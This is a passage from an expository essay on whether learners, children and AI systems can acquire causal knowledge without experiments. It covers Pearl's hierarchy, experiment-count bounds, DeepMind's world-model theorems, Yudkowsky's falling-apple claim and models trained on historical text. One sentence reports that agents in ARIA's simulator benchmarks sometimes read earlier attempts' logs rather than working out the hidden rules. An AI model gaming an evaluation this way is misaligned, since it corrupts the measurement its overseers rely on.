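Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that neither more computing time nor more data will help a system that can only represent questions at a lower level. With only the greenhouse records and no background knowledge, even a mind far more capable than ours could do no better than 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

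*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum error rate for learners that only observe. Suppose two models fit every observation equally well but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions. Any prediction a learner makes about those interventions will be wrong under at least one of the models, so its overall error rate must be at least 20% under one of them. More data of the same kind can't lower this minimum if the cases that would distinguish the models never occur naturally.

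They also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of digits in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based answers 26% of the time, the same rate as for answers based on ink colour. An ordinary test on held-out pictures would not have exposed the problem.

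### Getting causal knowledge without an experiment

The theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing about how the world works, which is rarely true. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) says that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. With the right assumptions, observation can sometimes replace an experiment.

If the woman in the greenhouse knows that the fan always starts before the pump, she can rule out "Y causes X", but she must still choose between "X causes Y" and a confounder. If she finds the thermostat and records its state as well, she sees that the pump runs 94.7% of the time when the thermostat is on and 5.3% when it's off, whether or not the fan is running. The average is 50%, which is how often the pump would run if she started the fan herself. In general, if Z is the only confounder, P(Y | do(X)) is the sum over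 the values *z* of P(Y | X, *z*) × P(*z*). Pearl warns that data on these three variables could neither confirm nor refute the assumption that Z is the only confounder.

Patterns among three variables can also reveal the direction of causation. Dead bulbs and tripped circuits occur independently, but both are correlated with dark lamps. If darkness caused both faults, or one fault caused darkness and darkness caused the other, the faults would tend to occur together. Since they don't, darkness must be their common effect. This reasoning assumes that there are no hidden causes and that no influences cancel exactly. Ibeling and Icard mention that a learner can recover the entire causal model from observations under stronger assumptions, namely that there are no hidden confounders, all influences are linear and the random noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

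Researchers can sometimes study an intervention they didn't make. During the Vietnam War, the United States drew birth dates by lot to decide whom to draft. The economist Joshua Angrist later compared the earnings of men with different lottery numbers to estimate how military service had affected their earnings. He didn't have to assign men to service himself, but he needed a process that did so regardless of their prospects. He also had to assume that a man's lottery number affected his earnings only through service, which would be false if men with unlucky numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft.

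A learner can also read about other people's interventions. The greenhouse's repair manual might say that the pump stops if someone unplugs the fan. Pearl argued in 2018 that the learning machines of the time worked almost entirely at the level of association, and so could not answer questions about interventions they had not encountered. That argument has less force against a model trained on human writing, which contains many reports of what happened when people did things. Pearl's scheme requires information about interventions, but the learner need not have carried them out. Someone must have done so, however, and there are no such reports for interventions that nobody has tried.

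### How many experiments does it take?

To find out which of N variables directly affect which others, an investigator who can randomise only one variable per experiment may need N − 1 experiments, even if she uses earlier results to choose each one. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that if she can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of each other, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are always enough. For a thousand variables, this cuts the number from 999 to 10.

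For each pair of variables, she needs an experiment that randomises one and leaves the other alone. She can do this by numbering the variables in binary. With eight variables, the numbers run from 000 to 111. She then runs three experiments, one for each digit position, and in each she randomises the variables that have a 1 in that position. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of the pair and not the other.

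She randomises variable 111 in every round, which would hide any effect of variable 000 on it. If the two show no association, she therefore can't tell whether they are unconnected or 000 affects 111. To find out, she needs a fourth round in which she only observes.

The result assumes that each round has enough data to show exactly which variables are independent, and that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased samples. In the greenhouse example, having no hidden causes would mean removing the thermostat, and she would then only need the experiment of starting the fan.

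Khanzadeh and colleagues study a related problem in which the learner has a list of fully specified models and wants to know what they imply about interventions. Their procedure finds an intervention for which the remaining models make different predictions, performs it, and discards the models whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no intervention within its resource limits would separate the models that remain. This is conjecture and refutation by intervention. On the digit pictures, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. Choosing interventions at random also led to correct conclusions whenever the true model was on the list, so careful choice affected only how much experimenting was needed.

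But if the true model is missing from the list, the procedure can stop at a wrong answer with high confidence. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked such answers with twenty more interventions chosen at random, which showed that 69% of them were wrong. The random interventions helped because they didn't depend on the hypotheses under test. A Bayesian who never considered the two-headed coin has the same problem, and might also benefit from some random trials.

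### What a capable agent must know

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that count against the view that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of the world, at least for agents that can cope with enough variety. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended this view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model. If he was right, a capable agent might have little use for causal knowledge, whatever its source.

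Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that has to make a good decision in many altered versions of its environment. It knows what somebody has changed in each version but cannot practise in it first. They prove that if the agent always decides optimally, in almost all environments its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links.

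The proof relies on the points at which an agent changes its decision, as a bet on whether the greenhouse pump is running illustrates. Suppose the agent is told that a random device forces the pump off with probability *p* and otherwise starts the fan. If X causes Y, the pump is running with probability 0.9 × (1 − *p*), so a good agent will bet that it's running until *p* reaches 4/9 and that it's off after that. Under the other two explanations, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − *p*), so "off" is the better bet as soon as *p* is above zero. Anyone who sees where the agent switches can therefore tell whether X causes Y, even if the agent has never represented the question.

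The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, and only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosing a patient. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to lift the second restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

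*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve many goals with several steps in one unchanging environment must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For example, an agent might have to choose between making a certain action succeed at most 50 times in 100 attempts and making it succeed more than 50 times. Its choice shows which goal it considers easier, and changing the threshold narrows down the action's probability of success.

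If the agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps and always achieves at least 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, the error in an estimate of a probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this is about 7.5 percentage points when *n* = 101 and about 0.75 when *n* = 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well on very long tasks.

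Short-sighted agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action, are an exception. Such an agent can act perfectly if it knows which action is best, even if it doesn't know how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour. Their main theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can see its full state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

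Neither theorem requires the agent to have obtained its model in a particular way. In their own test, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from those agents were more accurate. Random actions are interventions because nothing in the environment influences them, but the agents had not chosen them to test anything.

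The hierarchy theorem rules out learning a causal model from observation alone, without suitable assumptions. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't become robust, if its training data don't identify the model. A robust agent must therefore have had access to interventions, its own or someone else's, or have started with assumptions that happened to suit its world. This is much stronger support for the claim that robust agents need causal knowledge than for the claim that they need to experiment themselves.

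An agent has more reason to run its own experiments when it isn't told which environment it's in. Yamin and colleagues study agents that meet the same situation in different environments that call for opposite actions. To do nearly as well as possible in all of them, an agent must reach that situation with different memories in each, so it must already have observed some clue to which environment it's in. It may come across the clue without looking for it, but an agent that can't count on this has a reason to look for one.

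### When is an experiment worth its cost?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian agent never expects free information to make it worse off, provided it can use the information before it decides. The information has positive value if some result would change the agent's decision for the better, and otherwise it has none.

Suppose a pump that ran all the time would be worth 100 to the greenhouse's owner, and a device to keep the fan running costs 20. The pump now runs half the time, which is worth 50. If X causes Y, the device will raise that value to 90, a net gain of 20. Under the other explanations it does nothing, and she loses 20. If each explanation has a probability of 1/3, she would lose 6.67 on average, so she shouldn't buy it.

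A single free trial wouldn't help her. Even if the pump ran, the probability that X causes Y would rise only to 0.47, and buying the device would still be a losing bet. The trial would give her an expected 0.125 bits of information that she couldn't use. Two free trials would be worth about 2.07 to her. The pump would run in both with probability 0.44, which would raise the probability that X causes Y to 0.62 and make the device worth buying. If each trial cost 2, however, no plan of testing would be worth its cost.

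An agent that tries something new usually gives up the reward it would have earned from the familiar option. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.6, while an untried lever has a 0.3 probability of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives nothing. The agent loses 0.3 on average by trying the new lever once. If the lever turns out to be the good kind, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on each later pull, so each later pull adds 0.12 to the expected value of having tried. Trying is worthwhile only if at least three more pulls will follow, so an agent that doesn't look that far ahead will stick to the familiar lever.

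If the untried lever would also jam the machine permanently if it were bad, the agent should never try it, however many pulls remain, because it would be exchanging 0.6 per pull for an average of 0.3. A capable agent that declines to experiment is therefore evidence against the usefulness of experiments only if the expected gain from the experiments it turned down was greater than the expected loss.

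An agent can also misjudge what an experiment is worth. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, predicts with a version of Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. Laurent Orseau proved, in papers of 2010 and 2013, that AIXI can stop exploring too early and fail to learn to act optimally even with unlimited time. It may judge that the chance of finding something better isn't worth the reward it would lose by looking. If it then keeps to what it knows, it gets no evidence about the alternative, so its judgment never changes.

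AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter constructed one that makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from a particular course of action will lead to zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to that course for as long as it expects more than a very small reward from it. The belief may be completely false, but AIXI won't run the experiment that would show this, because it is nearly certain that the experiment would end all future reward.

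Other designs explore more persistently. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In 2016 Leike, Hutter, Orseau and Tor Lattimore proved that a version of this method comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour on average in a very wide range of environments. "Optimal" here means the best the agent can do from wherever its past actions have left it, so an agent can meet this standard even after it has permanently jammed the machine.

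## How far could a more capable mind get with few experiments?

Experiments take time and sometimes do damage, so any agent has a reason to learn as much as it can from each one. A mind far more capable than ours might learn so much from ordinary observation that it would rarely need to experiment. The best-known argument for this comes from a short story.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a grid. They can't reply, so they can only look for patterns. Two theories survive years of scrutiny. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a code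 for a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later, a second grid arrives that fits the five-dimensional theory but not the automaton theory.

The physicists in the story test their theories without running experiments. From time to time they show the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the data, and check how well the students' theories predict the next 224. This protects them from theories that fit only because somebody adjusted them to fit. The story is therefore an argument that a capable mind needs fewer interventions, but its characters still test hypotheses constantly. Once they gain access to the aliens' network, they also read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did.

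Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He then claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. Relativity would then be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He doesn't claim that three frames would show it to be true.

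He also accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from data. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If 1,024 theories are equally probable, any mind needs an average of at least ten yes-or-no observations to single out the right one. He argues that human scientists are nowhere near this limit. He doubts that any mind will come close to it, though he wouldn't bet on that at extreme odds.

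### What the frames could show

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal took the passage to mean that the superintelligence would find Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames, and relativity fairly probable after one frame each of an apple and some grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal considered the weaker reading but set it aside, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. For titotal, the question is whether the frames give the machine knowledge it can use.

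Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames per second and each pixel covers a millimetre. An apple that starts falling at the first frame has dropped about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. Those three positions are enough to calculate an acceleration. But if the camera rounds each position to the nearest millimetre, the answer could be off by up to 1.8 metres per second squared from the true value of about 9.8. Any three positions also fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the machine needs at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

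titotal grants that a few frames could reveal a great deal. If the apple turns slightly as it falls, for example, the machine could work out that it is a solid object in three dimensions. But later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones showed, so the twenty-first adds very little to the first twenty.

Newton also claimed that all masses attract each other, and a webcam can't show this. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of a slip in dividing force by mass, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a torsion balance, lead balls of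 about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Relativity would be harder still to detect. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are of order GM/Rc², or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, the correction is less than a nanometre, and a pixel covers more than a million times that distance.

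Averaging over many measurements would reduce the error, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. The machine would need about two trillion frames, or more than two thousand years of footage. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the machine doesn't know exactly how strong gravity is at the camera's location. A correction of 7 parts in 10 billion would look the same as a slightly stronger Newtonian pull.

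### Could simplicity favour relativity?

Relativity and Newton's theory predict the same pixels, so only the prior could favour relativity. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to shorter programs. If the program for relativity were 20 binary digits longer than Newton's, the odds against relativity would be about a million to one, whether the mind saw three frames or three million. If it were 20 digits shorter, the odds would favour relativity by the same margin before the mind saw any frames.

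titotal thinks simplicity counts against both theories. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or objects speed up unless something stops them, or the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the machine has to suppose that there is an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view.

Commenters who defended Yudkowsky disputed this way of measuring simplicity. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and a mind used to curved geometry might not consider flat space any simpler. They also pointed out that the easiest law to simulate may not be the simplest to state. titotal answered that Einstein had reasons to take curved spacetime seriously that a machine with three pictures would lack, such as Maxwell's equations and evidence that the speed of light is constant.

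Other commenters thought real footage would contain many more clues than the fall itself. Shadows show where the light comes from, drops of water bend light, and an apple can exist only in a world with chemistry, which Newton's laws of motion don't account for. But a picture of an apple can be made without a real one. titotal's own example pictures were computer graphics, produced by software that contained neither theory of gravity. A defender replied that even an artificial apple has to come from a world where someone could make it.

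A hypothesis that predicts pixels must also describe the camera, the scene in front of it and how light is converted into numbers. One commenter argued that this description would take far more bits than the laws of physics, so a learner that penalises length might accept a clumsier law if it made the description of the camera simpler. Another guessed that the description would fit in a megabyte, and that a few images could contain enough information to justify that length. Neither calculated the lengths, so their disagreement remains largely unresolved.

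Yudkowsky's literal claim still holds, mainly because it is so weak. A learner that starts with every computable theory is already considering relativity before it sees the first frame. Even titotal's spaceship example supports the claim. Someone inside a smoothly accelerating rocket couldn't tell it from a planet by watching apples fall, and Einstein built general relativity on that fact. A mind that listed the rocket as a possible explanation would have the starting point of the theory, but no reason yet to believe the theory.

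A mind that had the theory early would know where to look next. Relativity predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts how Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked this during the solar eclipse of 1919. A mind with both theories could skip watching apples fall and go straight to the eclipse. It would need far fewer observations than people did, but it would still need that one or another like it.

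### Programs that find laws in data

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that could find laws of motion in measurements of pendulums and similar devices. It searched for expressions whose value stays constant as the device moves, as the total energy of a frictionless pendulum does. In an online discussion that year about whether this supported Yudkowsky's claim, one side argued that the program had quickly done a task that would take a person years by hand, so people should expect more from a superintelligence on harder problems.

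A critic replied that the researchers had done most of the thinking. They had chosen heavy devices and short runs, so air resistance hardly mattered. They had also given the program positions and velocities instead of raw video and told it to look for conserved quantities. Yudkowsky agreed with the critic and said that the program's results didn't support what he had claimed about a superintelligence, and that the demonstration was mostly rigged.

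That seems right, because much of experimental work is choosing what to measure and removing what would obscure it. A more recent case has the same limitation. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo applied fairly simple AI techniques to data from particle discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s. The system found organising principles behind dozens of particles without being given the mathematics that physicists had used to find them over decades. This suggests that a better analyst could have reached the theory sooner from the same experiments, but physicists still had to discover the particles.

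### Training a machine on the past

Modern language models are trained on text about relativity, so it proves little if one of them can derive it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on knowledge from before about 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would show how far a machine can get with the experiments done by then.

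The cut-off date makes a big difference. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) dates Einstein's crucial idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, to 1907, when he was writing a review of relativity. He included the idea in the published review, so it might be in the training data of a model with a 1911 cut-off.

Michael Hla chose an earlier cutoff date for GPT-1900, a model he released in 2026. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). According to his model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained it on 22 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text from before 1900, followed by more physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to train it to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which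 light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

With prompts of this kind, the model sometimes wrote that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and it even suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason meaningfully but saw glimpses of intuition. These results were partly due to the prompts, because Hla knew which unexplained observations mattered and gave those to the model. Physicists in 1900 had many such observations and could not be sure which ones required new physics and which required a better instrument.

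Other developers have since trained larger models on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* lists TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913, and Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion and a cut-off of 1930. *History LLMs* describes a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text up to 1913. Talkie-1930 is the largest of these, but its later cut-off makes it less suitable for Hassabis's purpose, because its training text could include fifteen years of writing about general relativity.

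Even the largest of these models is weak. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well models represent the past, and Talkie-1930 did best when models were tested on the probability they assigned to authentic period answers. But in a comparison that included current models, Talkie's instruction-following version scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a model like this fails to discover relativity, the most likely explanation is that it isn't capable enough, so we would learn little about whether the evidence was sufficient. Training a stronger one may be difficult because much less text survives from before 1900.

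In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a broader test of whether AI can independently rediscover transformative breakthroughs. The AI can request experiments, and examiners refuse any that would have been impossible at the time. This suits the present question better than training on text alone, because examiners could compare the number of experiments a system requests with the number the original scientists needed.

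Another way to deal with memorised answers is to disguise the question. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do this in *AInstein* by restating known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, though a model might still recognise a famous problem. A simulated world with invented laws avoids this problem, since no textbook describes it. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, takes this approach in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), with benchmarks that require AI agents to find the hidden rules of a simulator. In early runs, ARIA found that agents with access to old logs sometimes tried to read earlier attempts instead of working out the rules themselves. This spoils the test, but using earlier results is a sensible way to avoid repeating experiments.

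### Can language models invent a new kind of explanation?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models could not have invented general relativity. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction (working out what follows from a rule), induction (finding a rule in many examples) and abduction (proposing an explanation for something surprising). He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but structurally incapable of the abduction that scientific invention requires.

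His main evidence is that Einstein had almost no errors to learn from when he developed general relativity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its only known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit. A machine that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had little reason to change the theory. It might have explained the drift by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan, instead of revising its account of space and time. Deduction couldn't have produced general relativity either, because deduction needs premises.

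According to Zahavy, Einstein got his premise by imagining a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist releases hit the floor just as they would under gravity. Zahavy believes Einstein drew on the bodily experience of weight. Since language models have no such experience, he suggests connecting them to simulated worlds where they can act.

Yudkowsky takes Einstein's success with little data as a sign that a better mind could manage with even less, while Zahavy thinks it suggests that Einstein wasn't learning from data the way machines do.

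Zahavy's argument understates how much Mercury mattered. Einstein said he knew by the summer of 1915 that his 1913 draft theory got the planet's orbit wrong. That November, his revised equations correctly gave the drift of about 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory left unexplained. The anomaly helped him choose between his own versions of the theory, though it didn't give him the idea of curved spacetime. He needed few new experiments because other people had already done many, including a long series that compared how strongly gravity pulls on an object with how strongly the object resists acceleration. By his time, these had shown that the two agree to about one part in a billion.

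Zahavy's definition of abduction also combines the ability to infer a hidden fact from known rules, as a mechanic does when she hears a noise and suspects a worn bearing, with the ability to invent a new rule. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tests whether language models can infer hidden hypotheses that explain observed behaviour, an ability it describes as poorly understood. A poor result on such a test would cast doubt on AI's ability to do science, but a good one wouldn't show that a model could invent a theory like relativity.

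ARC-AGI comes closer to testing the ability Zahavy has in mind. In the original puzzles, a solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. Zahavy says this takes an abductive leap, because there are too few examples for induction and no instructions to deduce from. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on this first version of the benchmark. So by Zahavy's standard, language models can make some abductive leaps. He could reply that the puzzles leave out physical sensation, which he thinks drove Einstein's insight. But he would then be claiming that new physics requires something like a body, and Einstein's recollections of how he thought are weak evidence for that.

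Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It could also identify the conflict between Newton's absolute time and Maxwell's equations. Researchers still dispute whether it could find the right assumption by itself, and nobody has tested this with a strong model that wasn't trained on the answer.

A new explanation may still be impossible to check. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. His approach reproduces the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. It covers only empty space, and RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* adds that researchers don't yet know whether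 it makes measurable predictions that differ from those of other theories. Physicists already have several such frameworks, including string theory, but Science 2.0 notes that they lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. A mind that could invent a hundred more would have the same problem until it found an observation for which their predictions differed.

### When can a simulation replace an experiment?

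Simulation works best when people know the relevant laws and a computer can work out their consequences in a reasonable time. Engineers can calculate a satellite's path before launch, for example. The rules of chess define the game completely, so a program that plays against itself is running real experiments.

However, a simulation can only work out the consequences of its own assumptions. A simulator built on Newton's theory will bend starlight by about 0.87 arcseconds, and no number of runs will reveal that the true figure is twice as large. In the same simulator, everything in Einstein's accelerating box falls alike, as it would under gravity, because the programmers gave each object a single mass for both inertia and gravity. Einstein took this equality to be a law that also applies to light and clocks, and only observations of the real world could show whether he was right. Simulators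 that learn from video have a related weakness. Zahavy says that current video generators show apples falling because unsupported objects usually fall in their training data, not because the generators model gravity.

Even with the right laws, the calculation may be too large. An ordinary computer needs up to 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* interacting quantum particles with two possible states each. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that work well for many molecules, and check them against laboratory measurements in cases where the approximations might fail. A more capable mind could find better approximations or build a quantum computer for some problems, but for others, making the substance and measuring it will remain the fastest way to find out what it does.

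Some numbers in physical laws have to be measured. Suppose a machine knows Newton's law of gravity, the Earth's radius and the exact acceleration of a falling apple. The acceleration equals GM/R², so the machine can calculate the product of G and the Earth's mass but not either one alone. The apple would fall in the same way if the Earth were twice as heavy and G were half as large. Cavendish's experiment could separate the two because he knew the mass of his lead balls. A future theory might explain why G has the value it does, but physicists would still have to measure G to test that theory.

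In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day. Measurements accurate to one part in a million are then useless after about 20 days, and a forecast that lasts 40 days would need measurements accurate to one part in a trillion. Even with a perfect model, a more capable mind could extend the forecast only by measuring more precisely or more often, which it could do by observing the weather without running experiments. It could still predict averages, such as how much rain a region gets in a typical year.

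Biology also depends on historical accidents. A protein made of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 standard types, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Physics allows an enormous number of these, and which ones a particular bacterium carries depends on mutations and chance survival over billions of years. No simulation that started from physics could recover that history, so somebody has to examine the bacterium. The resulting data can make later experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold 2 can predict the shapes of many proteins that nobody has examined in a laboratory, because it learned from protein shapes that people had measured.

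Where simulation fails, a machine may be able to run real experiments quickly. At Yale, Logan Wright's group lets Anthropic's model Claude control laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collect the data. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, an experiment can produce as much in one night as a person would in a week. But some processes can't be sped up. To learn how a drug affects people after ten years, researchers have to wait ten years, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. They can establish that the sign is reliable only by following some patients for the full ten years.

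## Do people test hypotheses without being taught?

Even a very capable mind can't learn some facts without experiments, but it might run them badly or not at all. Humans are the only known case of general intelligence, so it matters whether they experiment before anyone teaches them to. If they do, hypothesis testing can't be just a product of scientific culture.

### Children with puzzling toys

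In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed a red box with two levers to 64 preschoolers, whose average age was four years and nine months. One lever made a toy duck pop up and the other a straw puppet. With 16 of the children, the experimenter and the child always pressed the levers at the same moment, so the child couldn't tell which lever did what. The other 48 also saw each lever work by itself. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left each child alone with both boxes for a minute.

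Most of the children who knew how the red box worked spent more of the minute with the yellow one. Those who had seen only the ambiguous evidence spent longer, on average, with the red box. Twelve of these 16 children pressed each lever separately at some point, which was enough to find out what each lever did.

Some of the twelve were probably just playing rather than running a controlled experiment, because in the other groups between 31% and 50% of the children also pressed the levers one at a time, although they already knew the answer. Schulz and Bonawitz didn't check whether the children learned how the box worked, and they met most of them at a science museum, where curious children may be more common.

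A child who plays longer with a puzzling toy will stumble on more informative actions without understanding why they are informative. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, therefore looked for an action that children would have little reason to perform unless they wanted to find something out. They showed 60 preschoolers a machine that lit up and played music when the experimenter put certain beads on it. One group of 20 saw four beads that all worked, while the other 40 children saw two beads work and two fail. Every child then received two new pairs of beads, one glued together and one that could be separated, and saw that each pair set off the machine. Children who thought all beads worked had almost nothing left to discover, but those who had seen half of them fail couldn't tell whether one bead in each pair worked or both did.

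In the next minute, 19 of the 40 children who had seen beads fail pulled the loose pair apart and tried each bead by itself. Only one of the other 20 did. Otherwise, the groups tried about the same variety of actions, so the children who had seen beads fail weren't simply doing more things.

A second experiment, with 40 new children, used only the glued pair. Nine of the 20 children who had seen beads fail held the pair upright so that only one bead touched the machine, then turned it over to try the other, compared with one of the 20 who had seen every bead work. Nobody had shown them how, and the researchers hadn't thought of it until they saw a few children do it in a pilot study.

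An experimenter controlled the machine with a hidden switch, so the children's theory that a bead works by touching the machine was wrong. Turning the pair over was still a good test of that theory. About half of the children who had something to discover never ran the test, so the ability is common at four but far from universal.

### Infants and impossible objects

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, looked for something similar in 110 infants aged 11 months. In one scene, a toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, some infants saw the toy resting against the wall, and others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. The experimenter then showed them that the toy made a sound, such as a squeak. Only the infants who had seen the impossible result learned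 to connect the toy with the sound.

In another experiment, 40 infants had a minute to handle the toy and a new one. Those who had seen the toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it pushed off a ledge without falling tended to drop it. Stahl and Feigenson describe this as hypothesis testing, because banging an object can show whether it's solid and dropping it can show whether it needs support.

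This is weaker evidence than the bead experiments. Each comparison involved only 20 infants, and the result for dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The infants might also have been trying to make the strange event happen again rather than to find out what caused it.

Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, investigated whether surprised infants are looking for an explanation. After a toy appeared to pass through a wall, the experimenter turned the wall around to reveal a large hole in it. Infants who saw the hole no longer showed extra interest in the toy, and the longer they looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy. This suggests that surprise makes infants look for an explanation, though it doesn't show that they bang a toy to test one.

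### Is a child a scientist?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks these findings show that young children learn in much the same way as scientists. In *Scientific Thinking in Young Children*, Gopnik (2012) cites a study by Cristine Legare in which four-year-olds saw red blocks set off a machine and then saw a red block fail. Legare asked them why it had failed and let them play. The children used the failure to decide what to examine next, playing in ways that tested the explanations they had just given. In an earlier paper, *The Scientist as Child*, Gopnik goes further and argues that science may succeed largely because it uses mental abilities that evolved to help children learn.

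In *The theory theory thrice over*, the philosophers Bishop and Downes (2002) ask whether children are supposed to resemble individual scientists, an idealised scientist who always reasons correctly, or the scientific community. They argue that the comparison with individual scientists is false, and that the comparison with an idealised scientist isn't an empirical claim.

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn objects that children don't know what they are doing. In *What is Scientific Thinking and How Does it Develop?* (2010), she writes that young children "think with their theories, rather than about them". In one of her studies, children aged four to six saw pictures of a race in which one runner wore fancy shoes. The last picture showed that runner grinning and holding a trophy. When the researchers asked the children how they knew he had won, many four-year-olds said that he had fast sneakers,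 which explains why he might win but isn't evidence that he did. Even when the researchers asked how they could be sure, the four-year-olds cited evidence like the trophy less than a third of the time, whereas adults made no mistakes.

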